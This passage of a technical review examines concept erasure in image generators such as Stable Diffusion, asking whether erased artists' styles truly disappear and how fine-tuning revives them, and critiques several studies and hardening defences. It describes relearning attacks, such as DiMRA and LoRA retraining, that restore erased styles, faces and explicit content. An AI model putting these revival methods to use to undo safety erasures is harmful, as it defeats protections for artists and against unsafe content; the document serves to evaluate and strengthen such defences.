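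Polowczyk and colleagues' most direct evidence is a transfer test on explicit content. They trained the adapter on pictures of one group of people and generated pictures of another. The erased content returned in the generated pictures too, including features that none of the training pictures contained. They conclude that the model was recovering what it had learned before erasure, not just fitting the training set. The features absent from the training pictures support this, but the two groups have a lot in common, and without a control model it is hard to know how much would have carried over anyway.

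### Controls that could decide it

The cleanest test is to train the same adapter on the erased model and on a control model that never learned the style. But training a control model takes far too much compute for one artist's removal request. Even Blank Canvas Diffusion took 11,432 GPU-hours to train.

A version of this test that takes less compute could use styles that Stable Diffusion can't already produce, such as some of the filters in UnlearnCanvas. The tester would fine-tune one copy of the model on 60 styles and another on 59, erase the sixtieth style from the first copy, and then try to teach that style to both copies. This is enough to compare erasure methods, though it doesn't test the erasure of a particular artist's style.

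Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran this kind of control on small image generators. They removed a class of images, such as a handwritten digit, then compared how fast the model relearned it with how fast a model retrained without that class learned it. On digits, the unlearned model was slower than the control, which they took as a sign of real forgetting. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was faster, so it had kept some information about the removed images.

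A slow recovery doesn't prove that the style is gone, however. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it until it stopped using some of the rules, and then retrained it on those rules. The network took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a network with random weights took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression.

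ESD should have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the base model predicts 0.3 when the prompt names Van Gogh, and a fully trained ESD model predicts 0.1. A control model for which the name means nothing would predict about 0.2. To return to 0.3, the ESD model must move twice as far as the control, even if every layer that produces brushstrokes is intact. A second run with a made-up word in the captions would help. If the style returns quickly under the new word and slowly under the artist's name, the erasure mostly blocked the name.

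The tester can also teach the erased model an invented style that it can't have seen, for example from ten pictures an illustrator paints for the test. This needs no second model. If the invented style takes as long to learn as Van Gogh's, there is no evidence that the model retained any of Van Gogh's style. Some styles are easier to learn than others, so using several invented styles would be better.

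Training an adapter on landscapes and testing it on portraits doesn't separate recovery from new learning well, because a good adapter also transfers a newly learned style to new subjects. Ren and colleagues' adapters worked on 500 prompts unrelated to the training paintings, even though their base model had been trained on hardly any art.

A more revealing test checks for something the training pictures couldn't have taught. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does this with language models. It retrains the model on paragraphs about an erased topic, leaves out the answers to the test questions, and counts any recovered accuracy as knowledge that the erasure only suppressed. For Van Gogh, a tester could train on wheat fields and then prompt for *The Bedroom* by title. If the bed and chairs come back in the right places, the model didn't learn that layout from the wheat fields. Before this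 training, the base model has to reproduce the painting from its title and the erased model has to fail to. This won't work for most living illustrators, because the base model probably can't reproduce their individual pictures.

**Steps to the same score.** Final scores can hide a difference that shows up earlier in training. Here is a hypothetical example, in which the base model's top-3 rate for Van Gogh is 90%:

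| Training steps | Erased model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 6% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 18% |
| 200 | 76% | 38% |
| 400 | 83% | 60% |
| 800 | 86% | 85% |

At 800 steps, the Knowledge Recovery Score is (86 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 0.95 for the erased model and (85 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 0.94 for the control, which had nothing to recover. But the erased model reaches 60% after 100 steps, 75% fewer than the 400 the control needs.

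Suppose an invented style takes 380 steps to reach 60% on the erased model and 400 on the control. The erased model then isn't faster at learning styles in general, so the 300 steps it saved on Van Gogh are good evidence that some of his style survived erasure. If the invented style had also taken 100 steps on the erased model, that saving would not be evidence of this. Repeating the comparison with 3, 6, 12 and 24 paintings would show how many images each model needs, and several training runs per model would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

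### Studies without a control

MemoRa, the 100-step test and *Erased or Dormant?* all lack a control model. The formal criterion in *Erased or Dormant?*, by Liu and Zhang, counts a concept as still present if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives the model a nonzero chance of producing it. By that standard, the art-free model also contained Van Gogh's style, since a small adapter was enough to make it produce the style. The criterion measures how easily a model can learn a concept, which doesn't show whether the model had learned it before.

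Liu and Zhang also take the unusually high style scores after DreamBooth as a sign that the styles were still latent in the model, but recovery alone can't explain scores higher than the model had before erasure.

In some tests, the base model also helps produce the result, by generating the training pictures, supplying the training target or drawing the start of the image. In a probe by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the erased model finishes an image that the base model started. With ESD-x, the erased object appeared in 37.8% of images when the base model ran the first 5 of 50 steps, and in 54.8% when it ran the first 10. The erased model was the same both times, so the extra 17 points came from the base model's additional steps.

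A control model might also succeed with this kind of help. If both models get it, the gap between them still measures what the erasure left behind. Without a control, real paintings are the better choice.

### Looking inside the erased model

UCE and ESD-x don't change the layers that produce the brushwork, so anything those layers encoded about Van Gogh is still there, and no experiment is needed to show it. Whether anything remains is an open question for methods like ESD-u, SalUn and EraseDiff, which change weights throughout the U-Net.

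TINA+, the extension of *TINA*, examined activations in models from which ESD had erased one of four objects. For each object, it used 50 starting noises that made the erased model draw the object with an empty prompt. The noises looked alike, but the activations they produced in the middle of the U-Net fell into separate clusters, one per object. This is consistent with the models retaining knowledge of the erased objects. However, any network that can draw four different things probably has different activations for each, and the comparison doesn't include a network that never learned the objects.

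Work on image classifiers has a similar gap. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that networks that had supposedly forgotten a class still had internal features that separated it from the others. A linear classifier trained on those features recovered almost the original accuracy. But features learned from other classes often transfer, so the same test might also give high accuracy on a network that had never seen the class.

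A comparison of weights may be more useful. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) covers small networks that learned logical clauses. After erasing a clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network on unrelated ones and found that nearly all of the weight change ran along the direction of the erasure, reversing it. A developer who has the base weights could apply the same idea to a LoRA adapter, by computing

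$$\rho = \frac{\langle BA,\; W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{erased}}\rangle^2}{\lVert BA\rVert^2\,\lVert W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{erased}}\rVert^2}$$

The score $\rho$ is 1 if the adapter exactly reverses the edit, up to scale, and near 0 if it does something unrelated. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, erasing Van Gogh changed the matrix by $(-0.91, 0)$. An adapter that adds $(0.8, 0.3)$ has $\rho = 0.88$, so it mostly undoes the edit. A high value would suggest that the adapter is restoring the model's old way of producing the style. A low value is harder to interpret, because the adapter may have found another way to use what remains of the style in the model.

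### Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2

The Polish fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski was one of the most imitated artists in early image generators. In the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, he said that people had used his name as a prompt more than 400,000 times since September 2022, without his consent. In November 2022, Meyer reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* that prompts with his name had stopped producing his style after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.

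According to the company, this wasn't concept erasure. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied that the company had taken artists out of the training data and attributed the change to a new text encoder. Stability had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, and he said that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" while the new encoder's did not. Anyone who wanted them back would have to fine-tune the model. His account contradicts what Somepalli and colleagues had heard, that the developers had left Rutkowski's work out. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that legal worries played a part.

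In 2023 a user called Lykon trained a LoRA on Rutkowski's style and published it on Civitai, a site for sharing models. "This isn't perfect but it's close enough," Lykon wrote, according to Harrison Dupré in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*. Lykon also offered to take the LoRA down if Rutkowski asked.

The adapter may have either recovered Rutkowski's style or taught it to the model. If Mostaque was right, the new model had probably trained on some of Rutkowski's paintings and may have learned their look without connecting it to his name. If Somepalli and colleagues were right, the adapter taught the style from scratch. Nobody ran a control, and Harrison Dupré doesn't specify which version of Stable Diffusion the adapter was for. The distinction made no difference to Rutkowski, since anyone could download the adapter and imitate his style.

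### Whether the style remains and whether it is cheap

Whether a model still contains an erased style matters to a developer who has promised to remove an artist's influence and to a researcher comparing erasure methods. It also matters for revival, where the style comes back without anyone giving the model examples of it. An artist who wants people to stop imitating them may care only about how easily people can get the style.

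The control model sets a limit on how much erasure can help that artist. MemoRa's 500 steps took about 15 minutes. At that speed, the erased model in the hypothetical example reaches 60% in 3 minutes and the control in 12. Perfect erasure would make the erased model behave like the control, so it would delay an imitator by only 9 more minutes.

Ren and colleagues similarly conclude that leaving artists out of the training data may not protect them if a few pictures are enough to copy a style. They showed the painter Alan Kenny images from an adapter they had trained, with his permission, on 11 of his works. He found the compositions weak, but he recognised himself in the pictures and said that other people would too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time". The base model had been trained on almost no art, so there was nothing of his to erase. To protect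 an artist like him from imitators, a developer would have to make the model harder to train on his style than one that had never been trained on it.

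## Testing whether training on other images brings the style back

If an erased style returns after training on images that don't show it, the model has probably recovered the style rather than learned it anew. Three groups have tested this with Van Gogh's style, and a fourth has tested it with celebrities, a film character and objects. The training images range from Impressionist landscapes to portraits of actors, which affects what the tests can show.

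### Ten art styles, one after another

*The Illusion of Unlearning* used GPT-4o to list ten styles related to Van Gogh's, from close to distant: "vivid and expressive landscape", Fauvism, Impressionism, Expressionism, Neo-Impressionism, Symbolism, Art Nouveau, Abstract Expressionism, Cubism and Surrealism. GPT-4o then wrote 50 prompts for each style, with instructions not to mention Van Gogh, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium turned them into 500 pictures. Versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style erased were then trained on all ten styles, one after another, apparently starting with the closest, for eight epochs (passes through the pictures) per style.

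The table shows how often a classifier found Van Gogh's style in 100 images. The base model's rate is 98%. The recovery column gives the Knowledge Recovery Score, calculated from the first and last rates, and the revival point is the number of styles after which Van Gogh's style counts as having returned.

| Erasure method | Before training | After 4 styles | After 7 styles | After 10 styles | Recovery | Revival point |
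|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0% | 7% | 7% | 13% | 0.13 | None |
| ESD-u | 8% | 29% | 43% | 44% | 0.40 | 5 |
| EraseDiff | 13% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 0.55 | 1 |
| SalUn | 15% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 0.66 | 1 |
| UCE | 31% | 53% | 51% | 53% | 0.33 | 0 |
| SPM | 73% | 46% | 42% | 75% | Not meaningful | 0 |
| Concept Ablation | 96% | 93% | 89% | 94% | Not meaningful | 0 |

For ESD-u the score is (44 − 8) / (98 − 8) = 0.40, so training on other styles restored two fifths of what the erasure had removed. SalUn lost two thirds of its erasure. Receler kept the most of its erasure, but that result applies only if its erasers stay attached to the model.

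Concept Ablation and SPM had barely erased the style, so we can't learn much about revival from them. SPM's rate fell by 31 points and then rose by 33, which is more than chance would explain with 100 images. Fine-tuning evidently changes how the whole model handles style, and it can move the rate in either direction. ESD-u's CLIP score fluctuated less. It rose above the threshold of 0.33 but fell to 0.32 after the tenth style, so someone testing only the final model would have concluded that the erasure had held.

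EraseDiff and SalUn also failed on Picasso. EraseDiff's rate rose from 19% to 72% after seven concepts, then fell to 53%. SalUn's rose from 23% to 69% after four concepts and ended at 56%. UCE again started high, at 51%.

### How unrelated the other images were

*The Illusion of Unlearning* claims in its abstract that erased concepts return even after training on general or unrelated prompts. For Van Gogh, however, the training pictures were related to his work. He painted vivid, expressive landscapes, learned from the Impressionists, and influenced the Fauves and Expressionists. Stable Diffusion 3 may well produce thick strokes and a swirling sky when prompted for an Expressionist village.

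Most of the test prompts ask for swirling or starry scenes, so a model that has just been trained on Expressionism could pass a prompt like "Starry night over a bustling cityscape, Van Gogh style" without relearning any link between his name and his style. This probably accounts for some of ESD-u's 36 points.

To avoid contamination in the golf ball test, the researchers used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of pictures of golf clubs and tees. It is harder to judge whether an Expressionist landscape contains Van Gogh's style than whether a picture contains a golf ball.

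The timing also suggests that the close neighbours drive the recovery. ESD-u's rate rose by 35 points over the first seven styles and by 1 point over the last three, Abstract Expressionism, Cubism and Surrealism. For golf balls, it reached 53% after seven concepts and rose by 1 more point after frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. But recovery may have levelled off by then, and because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, the experiment can't show what effect training on piano keyboards alone would have had.

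### Celebrities, Iron Man and LoRA after UCE

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied the same effect, which they call concept resurgence, in *Unstable Unlearning*. The revised version of their paper covers seven erasure methods but has no test on artistic style. In the largest test, they erased 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They also erased Iron Man and trained on other characters such as Gandalf and Shaggy, and erased cars, ships and birds and trained on other objects. They used LoRA for 1,000 steps, except after UCE, where they trained all the weights.

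The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept before and after this training. SDD is related to ESD and trains the model to treat the target's name like an empty prompt.

| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
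| ScissorHands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The celebrity results are the clearest evidence that ESD leaves the erased concept in the weights, because pictures of Elizabeth Taylor can't teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with ESD rising from 29.1% to 92.9%. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps on the 250 pictures brought some of them back.

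For someone erasing one artist, the Iron Man column is probably the better guide because it also involves a single name. Revival was much weaker in that column, though the figures are rough (ESD's 10% has a margin of about 7 points). Suriyakumar and colleagues found that revival after ESD increases sharply with the number of concepts erased at once, while the other six methods showed no such trend. More artists' styles are therefore likely to come back when a developer uses ESD to erase a long list of them.

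UCE is the exception throughout the table, even though it faced harsher training. Suriyakumar and colleagues also applied LoRA after erasing celebrities with UCE and found no sign of revival. Training all the weights, or only the cross-attention weights, brought the rate to at most 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. They attribute UCE's resistance to its direct edit of the name, and suspect that MACE's LoRA stage makes MACE more vulnerable.

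It is unclear whether LoRA is generally gentler than full fine-tuning. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that, on explicit and violent content, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to most robust methods, while weak methods failed under both.

Fine-tuning also sometimes caused a model with cars erased to draw a car when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened for at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts, and never when the erasure method was SalUn, ScissorHands or EraseDiff. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test whether the same happens with styles, such as a Van Gogh sky appearing in a picture whose prompt doesn't mention him.

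### Training on the rest of a style benchmark

The largest revival of an erased style comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They took the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that UnlearnCanvas's developers had fine-tuned on the benchmark, erased its Van Gogh style, and then trained the model on pictures in all the other styles. They call this retraining attack DiMRA, and the person running it doesn't need to know which style the developer erased.

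The model generated the nearly 20,000 extra pictures before erasure, and training ran for 10,000 steps. Before this training, a classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for at most 2% of images from any erased model. The table shows the highest rate reached during training, which depends on the number of erasure steps.

| Erasure method | Erased for 1,000 steps | Erased for 2,000 steps | Erased for 5,000 steps |
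|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| ScissorHands | 60% | 35% | 12% |

Training on other styles for 400 steps was enough to undo the erasure by Concept Ablation, ESD and EraseDiff. Longer erasure protected SalUn and ScissorHands much better but hardly helped the other methods. Yuan and colleagues consider the 5,000 steps in the table excessive, because fine-tuning the original model on the whole benchmark took only 20,000.

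These rates look far worse than ESD-u's 44% in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, but the test also made revival much easier. It used forty times as many pictures, top-3 scoring and the highest value reached along the way. The training captions and test prompts shared the template "An image of {CLASS} in {ART STYLE} style". Since the base model made the pictures, training on them pulled the erased model back towards the base model's behaviour. Yuan and colleagues assume that an outsider could generate equally good pictures with the erased model, which seems plausible for SalUn but less so for ESD, whose images after erasure were noticeably worse.

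A test on small models suggests that the choice of training images affects how often a removed class returns. Yuan and colleagues used SalUn to remove one CIFAR-10 class at a time, then trained on the other nine classes. When they trained on the same images that SalUn had used to preserve those nine classes, the removed class came back in 51% of images, averaged over five classes. With new images of the same nine classes, this fell to 33%.

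Yuan and colleagues left out UCE because they classify it as a filter, and they argue that people can delete filters from the code. But UCE writes its edit into the weights, so it can't be deleted that way. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a UCE model would resist the same attack.

### Two studies that disagree about UCE

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated the ten-stage training to get baselines for a hardening method. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the same two thresholds for revival. Both sets of classifier rates below are for undefended models. The second rate in the left pair is the rate after all ten concepts, and the second in the right pair is the highest rate at any stage.

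| Method and target | *The Illusion of Unlearning*, before → after | Aladawi and colleagues, before → highest |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | 8% → 44% | about 5% → 71% |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | Not reported | about 5% → 19% |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 31% → 53% | 11% → 24% |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| ESD-u, golf ball | 0% → 54% | about 5% → 75% |
| UCE, golf ball | 1% → 11% | 80% → 95% |
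| Receler, golf ball | 0% → 4% | about 5% → 20% |

The studies agree on ESD-u, with Van Gogh revival points of 5 and 6. They seem to contradict each other on UCE. *The Illusion of Unlearning* rates it as failed for Van Gogh, while Aladawi and colleagues rate it as robust, and these ratings are reversed for golf balls.

Most of this comes from how well UCE had erased each target before the training. In each study UCE erased one target properly and left the other largely in place, and the badly erased target ended high. UCE is a formula that gives the same result for the same inputs, so the two groups must have used different inputs, such as a different anchor, preserve list or way of encoding the name. Aladawi and colleagues suspect the settings and the text-embedding format. *The Illusion of Unlearning* mapped each target to a general concept, which for the golf ball was "outdoor activity".

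The two studies differ less in their measured increases than in their verdicts, with Van Gogh's rate rising by 22 points in one and 13 in the other. If the model of Aladawi and colleagues had gained 22 points, it would have reached 33% and passed the classifier threshold of 30%. Their samples also look small. Their golf-ball rates for undefended models are all multiples of 5%, which fits 20 images, and the Van Gogh rates of 19%, 24% and 71.4% fit 4, 5 and 15 images out of 21. With 21 images, a measured 24% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and two more images classified as Van Gogh would have changed the verdict on UCE from robust to revived.

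The safest reading is that a well-erased UCE model resists revival, as the celebrity results also suggest, but that UCE often doesn't erase a style well. The evidence on ESD-x is thinner. Aladawi and colleagues found that Van Gogh's style did not return after erasure with ESD-x. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* shows it returning in a page of sample images labelled ESD-x, but gives no rates for that model. Suriyakumar and colleagues provide some support for the first result, since erasure in the cross-attention layers reduced revival in their tests on a celebrity and Iron Man.

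### Overlapping gradients

Nobody has established why training on other images undoes an erasure, but the most common proposal is that the two kinds of training pull on the same weights. Aladawi and colleagues, who credit the idea to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, write it as a condition on two gradients. Revival happens, they say, when the gradient of the new training loss and the gradient of the erasure loss have a positive product. The sign looks wrong. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss and $\eta$ the step size. A training step then changes the erasure loss to approximately

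$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) - \eta\, g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{erase}}(\theta)$$

When the product is positive, the step lowers the erasure loss and strengthens the erasure, so the product must be negative for the step to undo it. The underlying idea still holds with this correction.

The earlier example with two-number embeddings shows how training on other images could bring a style back. Erasing Van Gogh, at $(1, 0)$, without preserving Monet, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, left the matrix $(0.09, 0.5)$ and cut Monet's output from 1 to 0.45. Suppose someone then trains this model on Monet's paintings until his output is back at 1. Gradient descent can change the matrix only along Monet's embedding, so the matrix ends at about $(0.42, 0.94)$. Van Gogh's output rises from 0.09 to 0.42, recovering 36% of what the erasure removed, even though the training used only Monet's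 paintings.

If Monet had been on the preserve list, his output would have been 0.93, leaving little to repair. The same training would have raised Van Gogh's output only from 0.13 to 0.17. Training on the third painter, at $(0, 1)$, would not change Van Gogh's output.

So revival in this example depends on how similar the new captions are to the erased name and how much the erasure damaged the concepts in those captions. Both factors fit some of the evidence. UCE explicitly protects neighbours and resists revival. ESD badly damages other artists' styles when it erases 100 styles, and if it does the same to celebrities, training on ten of them would repair the damage and also bring back the erased faces. But none of these studies tested this directly by varying the preserve list and then measuring revival.

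The example also suggests that ESD-u is more fragile than ESD-x partly because the layers they change receive different inputs. The cross-attention key and value matrices, which ESD-x changes, receive the caption, so training on a caption without Van Gogh's name only indirectly affects how they process his embedding. The layers that ESD-u changes receive image features, and any landscape has many features in common with a Van Gogh landscape. Aladawi and colleagues say that ESD-u is more fragile because it changes the weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, but that can't be the whole reason, because fine-tuning the full U-Net updates cross-attention too.

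After ESD-x, golf balls came back, with a revival point of 4 and a peak of 55%, but Van Gogh's style did not. Aladawi and colleagues argue that a network stores an object compactly and spreads a style over many layers, so more weights have to change before a style returns. A simpler explanation may be that the captions contained the word "golf", which is half of the erased name. The list in *The Illusion of Unlearning* starts with golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges, and Aladawi and colleagues may have used a similar one. After SalUn, Van Gogh's revival point in *The Illusion of Unlearning* was 1 and the golf ball's was 3, which is also evidence against the idea that styles return more slowly.

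Captions that do name the artist can bring back a style erased by UCE, because the gradient then points directly at the erased embedding. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* restored Van Gogh's style after UCE with 100 steps of LoRA training. A model can therefore pass a revival test that trains on other images while the style is fully intact, so passing is not evidence that the style is gone.

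### Erasure losses that never settle

Yuan and colleagues propose a different cause. Training the base model brought its weights close to a minimum of the ordinary training loss. Erasure pushes the weights away from that minimum, while a second loss, computed on images the model should retain, keeps them nearby. If the erasure loss never converges, the weights end up on a slope, and any further ordinary training lets them move back to where they started. In the Monet example, the slope comes from the gap between the output for Monet, 0.45, and the correct value of 1.

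This explanation fits methods that maximise the loss on the target, since their training objective has no minimum. Yuan and colleagues also tested one of these on the small CIFAR-10 models, and after 1,000 steps of erasure the removed class came back in almost every image. The explanation fits ESD less well, because ESD has a fixed training target but reverted just as completely as the rest. A method that can converge may still revert if its end point lies on a slope of the ordinary loss.

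As evidence, they measured how often a prompt for Van Gogh still produced the substitute style, Abstractionism, during the attack. For SalUn, the lowest value was 9% after 1,000 steps of erasure and 40% after 5,000, and the rate of Van Gogh images fell as this value rose. Some of that relationship is automatic, because an image that clearly looks like Abstractionism is unlikely to look like Van Gogh too. Stronger evidence is that their own method, which is designed to converge, resisted the attack best.

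### A proof that revival is inevitable

Suriyakumar and colleagues claim to prove that some revival is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the erased concept at all. The proof uses a much simpler model, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from a noisy image $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, with the loss $\lVert W x_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$. The concept is a set of directions $C$, and after a perfect erasure $W$ outputs nothing in those directions. The gradients on the new images span another set of directions, $S$. With $P_C$ and $P_S$ as the projections onto the two sets, the bound is

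$$\lVert P_C \nabla L\rVert_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_S P_C P_S)$$

The left side is the part of the gradient that points back into the erased directions. If it is above zero, training starts to change what the erasure set.

The trouble is $\gamma$, which is a smallest eigenvalue. It measures the overlap for whichever direction in $S$ overlaps with $C$ the least. If a single direction in $S$ is orthogonal to $C$, then $\gamma = 0$, and the bound says only that a length is at least zero. (Read literally, $\gamma$ is zero even more often, because every direction outside $S$ has eigenvalue zero. The charitable reading counts only directions inside $S$.)

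In the two-number example, let $C$ be Van Gogh's direction, $(1, 0)$. If the new training involves only Monet's direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $\gamma = 0.36$, and at $\alpha_t = 0.5$ the bound is $2 \times 0.71 \times 0.6 = 0.85$. Adding the third painter, $(0, 1)$, increases the overlap, since the new training then spans the whole plane, including Van Gogh's direction. But the bound drops to zero, because $(0, 1)$ is orthogonal to $C$. The same happens whenever the new images span more directions than the concept, since some combination of those directions must then be orthogonal to it. Several hundred varied pictures would nearly always span more directions, so the claim that "any overlap suffices" does not follow from this bound.

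One step of the proof gives a stronger result with no overlap term. For any unit vector $v$ in the erased directions, the gradient's component along $v$ has size $2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, whatever the new images show. This is because training adds noise in every direction of every image, so a model that outputs nothing along $v$ fails to predict the noise there, and training on any image will correct it. Under the proof's assumptions, the gradient along the erased directions would be as large for dog photographs as for Monets.

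But a push into the erased directions isn't the same as getting the concept back. Along $v$, the weight that minimises the loss is

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t \lambda + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

where $\lambda$ is how much the training images vary in that direction. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, a base model trained on images with $\lambda = 1$ has $w = 0.71$, and the erased model has $w = 0$. If the new images contain nothing of the concept, $\lambda$ is 0 and training heads for $w = 1.41$. The weight passes its old value on the way and settles where the model treats everything along $v$ as noise and removes it. Finished training would suppress the concept, which is the opposite of revival.

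The linear model also has no prompt. Erasing a concept from it means making it ignore part of every image, whereas ESD and UCE change how a model responds to a concept's name. The linear model is too different from Stable Diffusion to show that revival is inevitable, and the UCE results suggest that it isn't.

Suriyakumar and colleagues add a second bound based on curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. A small gradient can cause a large change where the curvature is low. With a gradient of 0.1, the best step has length 0.05 if the curvature is 2 and 0.5 if it is 0.2. They argue that an erased concept may lie in directions where the new images vary little, so that small gradients move the weights a long way. The intuition is reasonable, but the bound contains the same $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and becomes zero in the same cases. They also state it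 for every update in the erased directions, but the proof covers only the single best step along the gradient.

### Running the test on a style

A tester can reuse the relearning set-up with different pictures, training one LoRA on ordinary photographs, another on painters whose styles are far from the target, and a third on close neighbours such as the Impressionists. The rank, the number of pictures and the number of steps should match the relearning run. No caption should contain any part of the artist's name, and the tester should check the neighbours' pictures for the target style. The tester should also try full fine-tuning in a separate run, because some users will do it and LoRA tests may underestimate how much it weakens the erasure.

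Photographs are the most informative of the three and the least studied. None of the Van Gogh tests here used photographs alone, so they don't show whether a user who trains on pictures of a dog would get the erased style back. If the style returns only after training on Impressionist paintings, those paintings may have taught the model some of the look. Running the prompts without the artist's name, before and after training, shows how much.

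## Hardening an erased model against relearning

Hardening is extra training that a developer runs before publishing the weights, meant to make an erasure survive later fine-tuning. To protect an artist from imitators, it has to make the style harder to relearn than it would be for a model that never saw it to learn. Testing this requires fine-tuning the hardened model on pictures of that style, which researchers have done for few defences. They have tested most only by training on other pictures or searching for prompts that still produce the erased concept.

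### Simulating the imitator's training

The method in *IMMA* simulates the imitator's training and changes the weights to make that training fail. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_2, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L(x_1, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's weights, $\phi$ is a LoRA adapter, $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $c$ is the caption, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two batches of pictures in the target style. The inner problem is to train the adapter to draw the style. The outer problem is to change the model so that the adapter does badly on other pictures in the same style. Training the adapter fully in every round would take too long, so IMMA trains it for one gradient step per round and carries the adapter over to the next. IMMA changes only the model's cross-attention weights.

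The IMMA paper tests its method on models from which ESD had erased eight artists' styles or ten kinds of object. The researchers hardened each model with 20 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a LoRA on 20 different pictures for 20 epochs. Without hardening, LoRA brought the erased concepts back within a few epochs, and the paper reports that it was worse at doing so on the hardened models.

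This is the right kind of test, but a mild one. Both sets of pictures came from the same model and described the same artist, so the relearning run closely resembled the one that IMMA had trained against. The measure also leaves the main question open. It is the share of similarity to reference pictures that hardening takes away:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M(x_r, x_A) - M(x_r, x_I)}{M(x_r, x_A)}$$

where $M$ is an image similarity, $x_r$ are the reference pictures, and $x_A$ and $x_I$ are the pictures after LoRA without and with IMMA. If the similarity is 0.60 without hardening and 0.45 with it, the ratio is 0.25. A reader can't tell from this whether an artist would still recognise the style at 0.45.

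Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, added a penalty for the imitator. Their method also simulates fine-tuning on the target, but it tries to make related harmless concepts break down when someone relearns the target. In each round, a copy of the model takes a training step on pictures of the target, $\theta' = \theta - \tau \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta)$. The method then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ to minimise

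$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L_{\text{target}}(\theta') - \zeta\,\big[L_{\text{retain}}(\theta') - L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

alongside an ordinary erasure loss such as ESD's. The copy should still be bad at the target, and it should have become worse at the concepts to keep. For a small step $\tau$, this is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L_{\text{target}} + \tau\,\lVert g_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_{\text{retain}}$$

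where the $g$ terms are the gradients of the two losses. The middle term makes the gradient on the target small, which slows relearning. The last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions. Suppose $g_{\text{target}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{retain}} = (-0.5, 1)$. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 on the target then lowers the target's loss by 0.1 and raises the loss on the retained concepts by 0.05.

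The middle term may do little to prevent relearning with LoRA. The 100-step LoRA test in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient still produces a normal-sized step. Gao and colleagues report nearly the same results with Adam as with plain gradient descent, but only for explicit content.

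### What meta-unlearning achieved and what it costs

Gao and colleagues erased the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan from SDXL with ESD-u. They then fine-tuned the erased models for 100 steps on images generated by FLUX.1 from five prompts per artist, such as "A running fox by Kelly McKernan". The styles returned in the ordinary ESD models but not in the hardened ones. The evidence is a page of sample images without rates, and the training was ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

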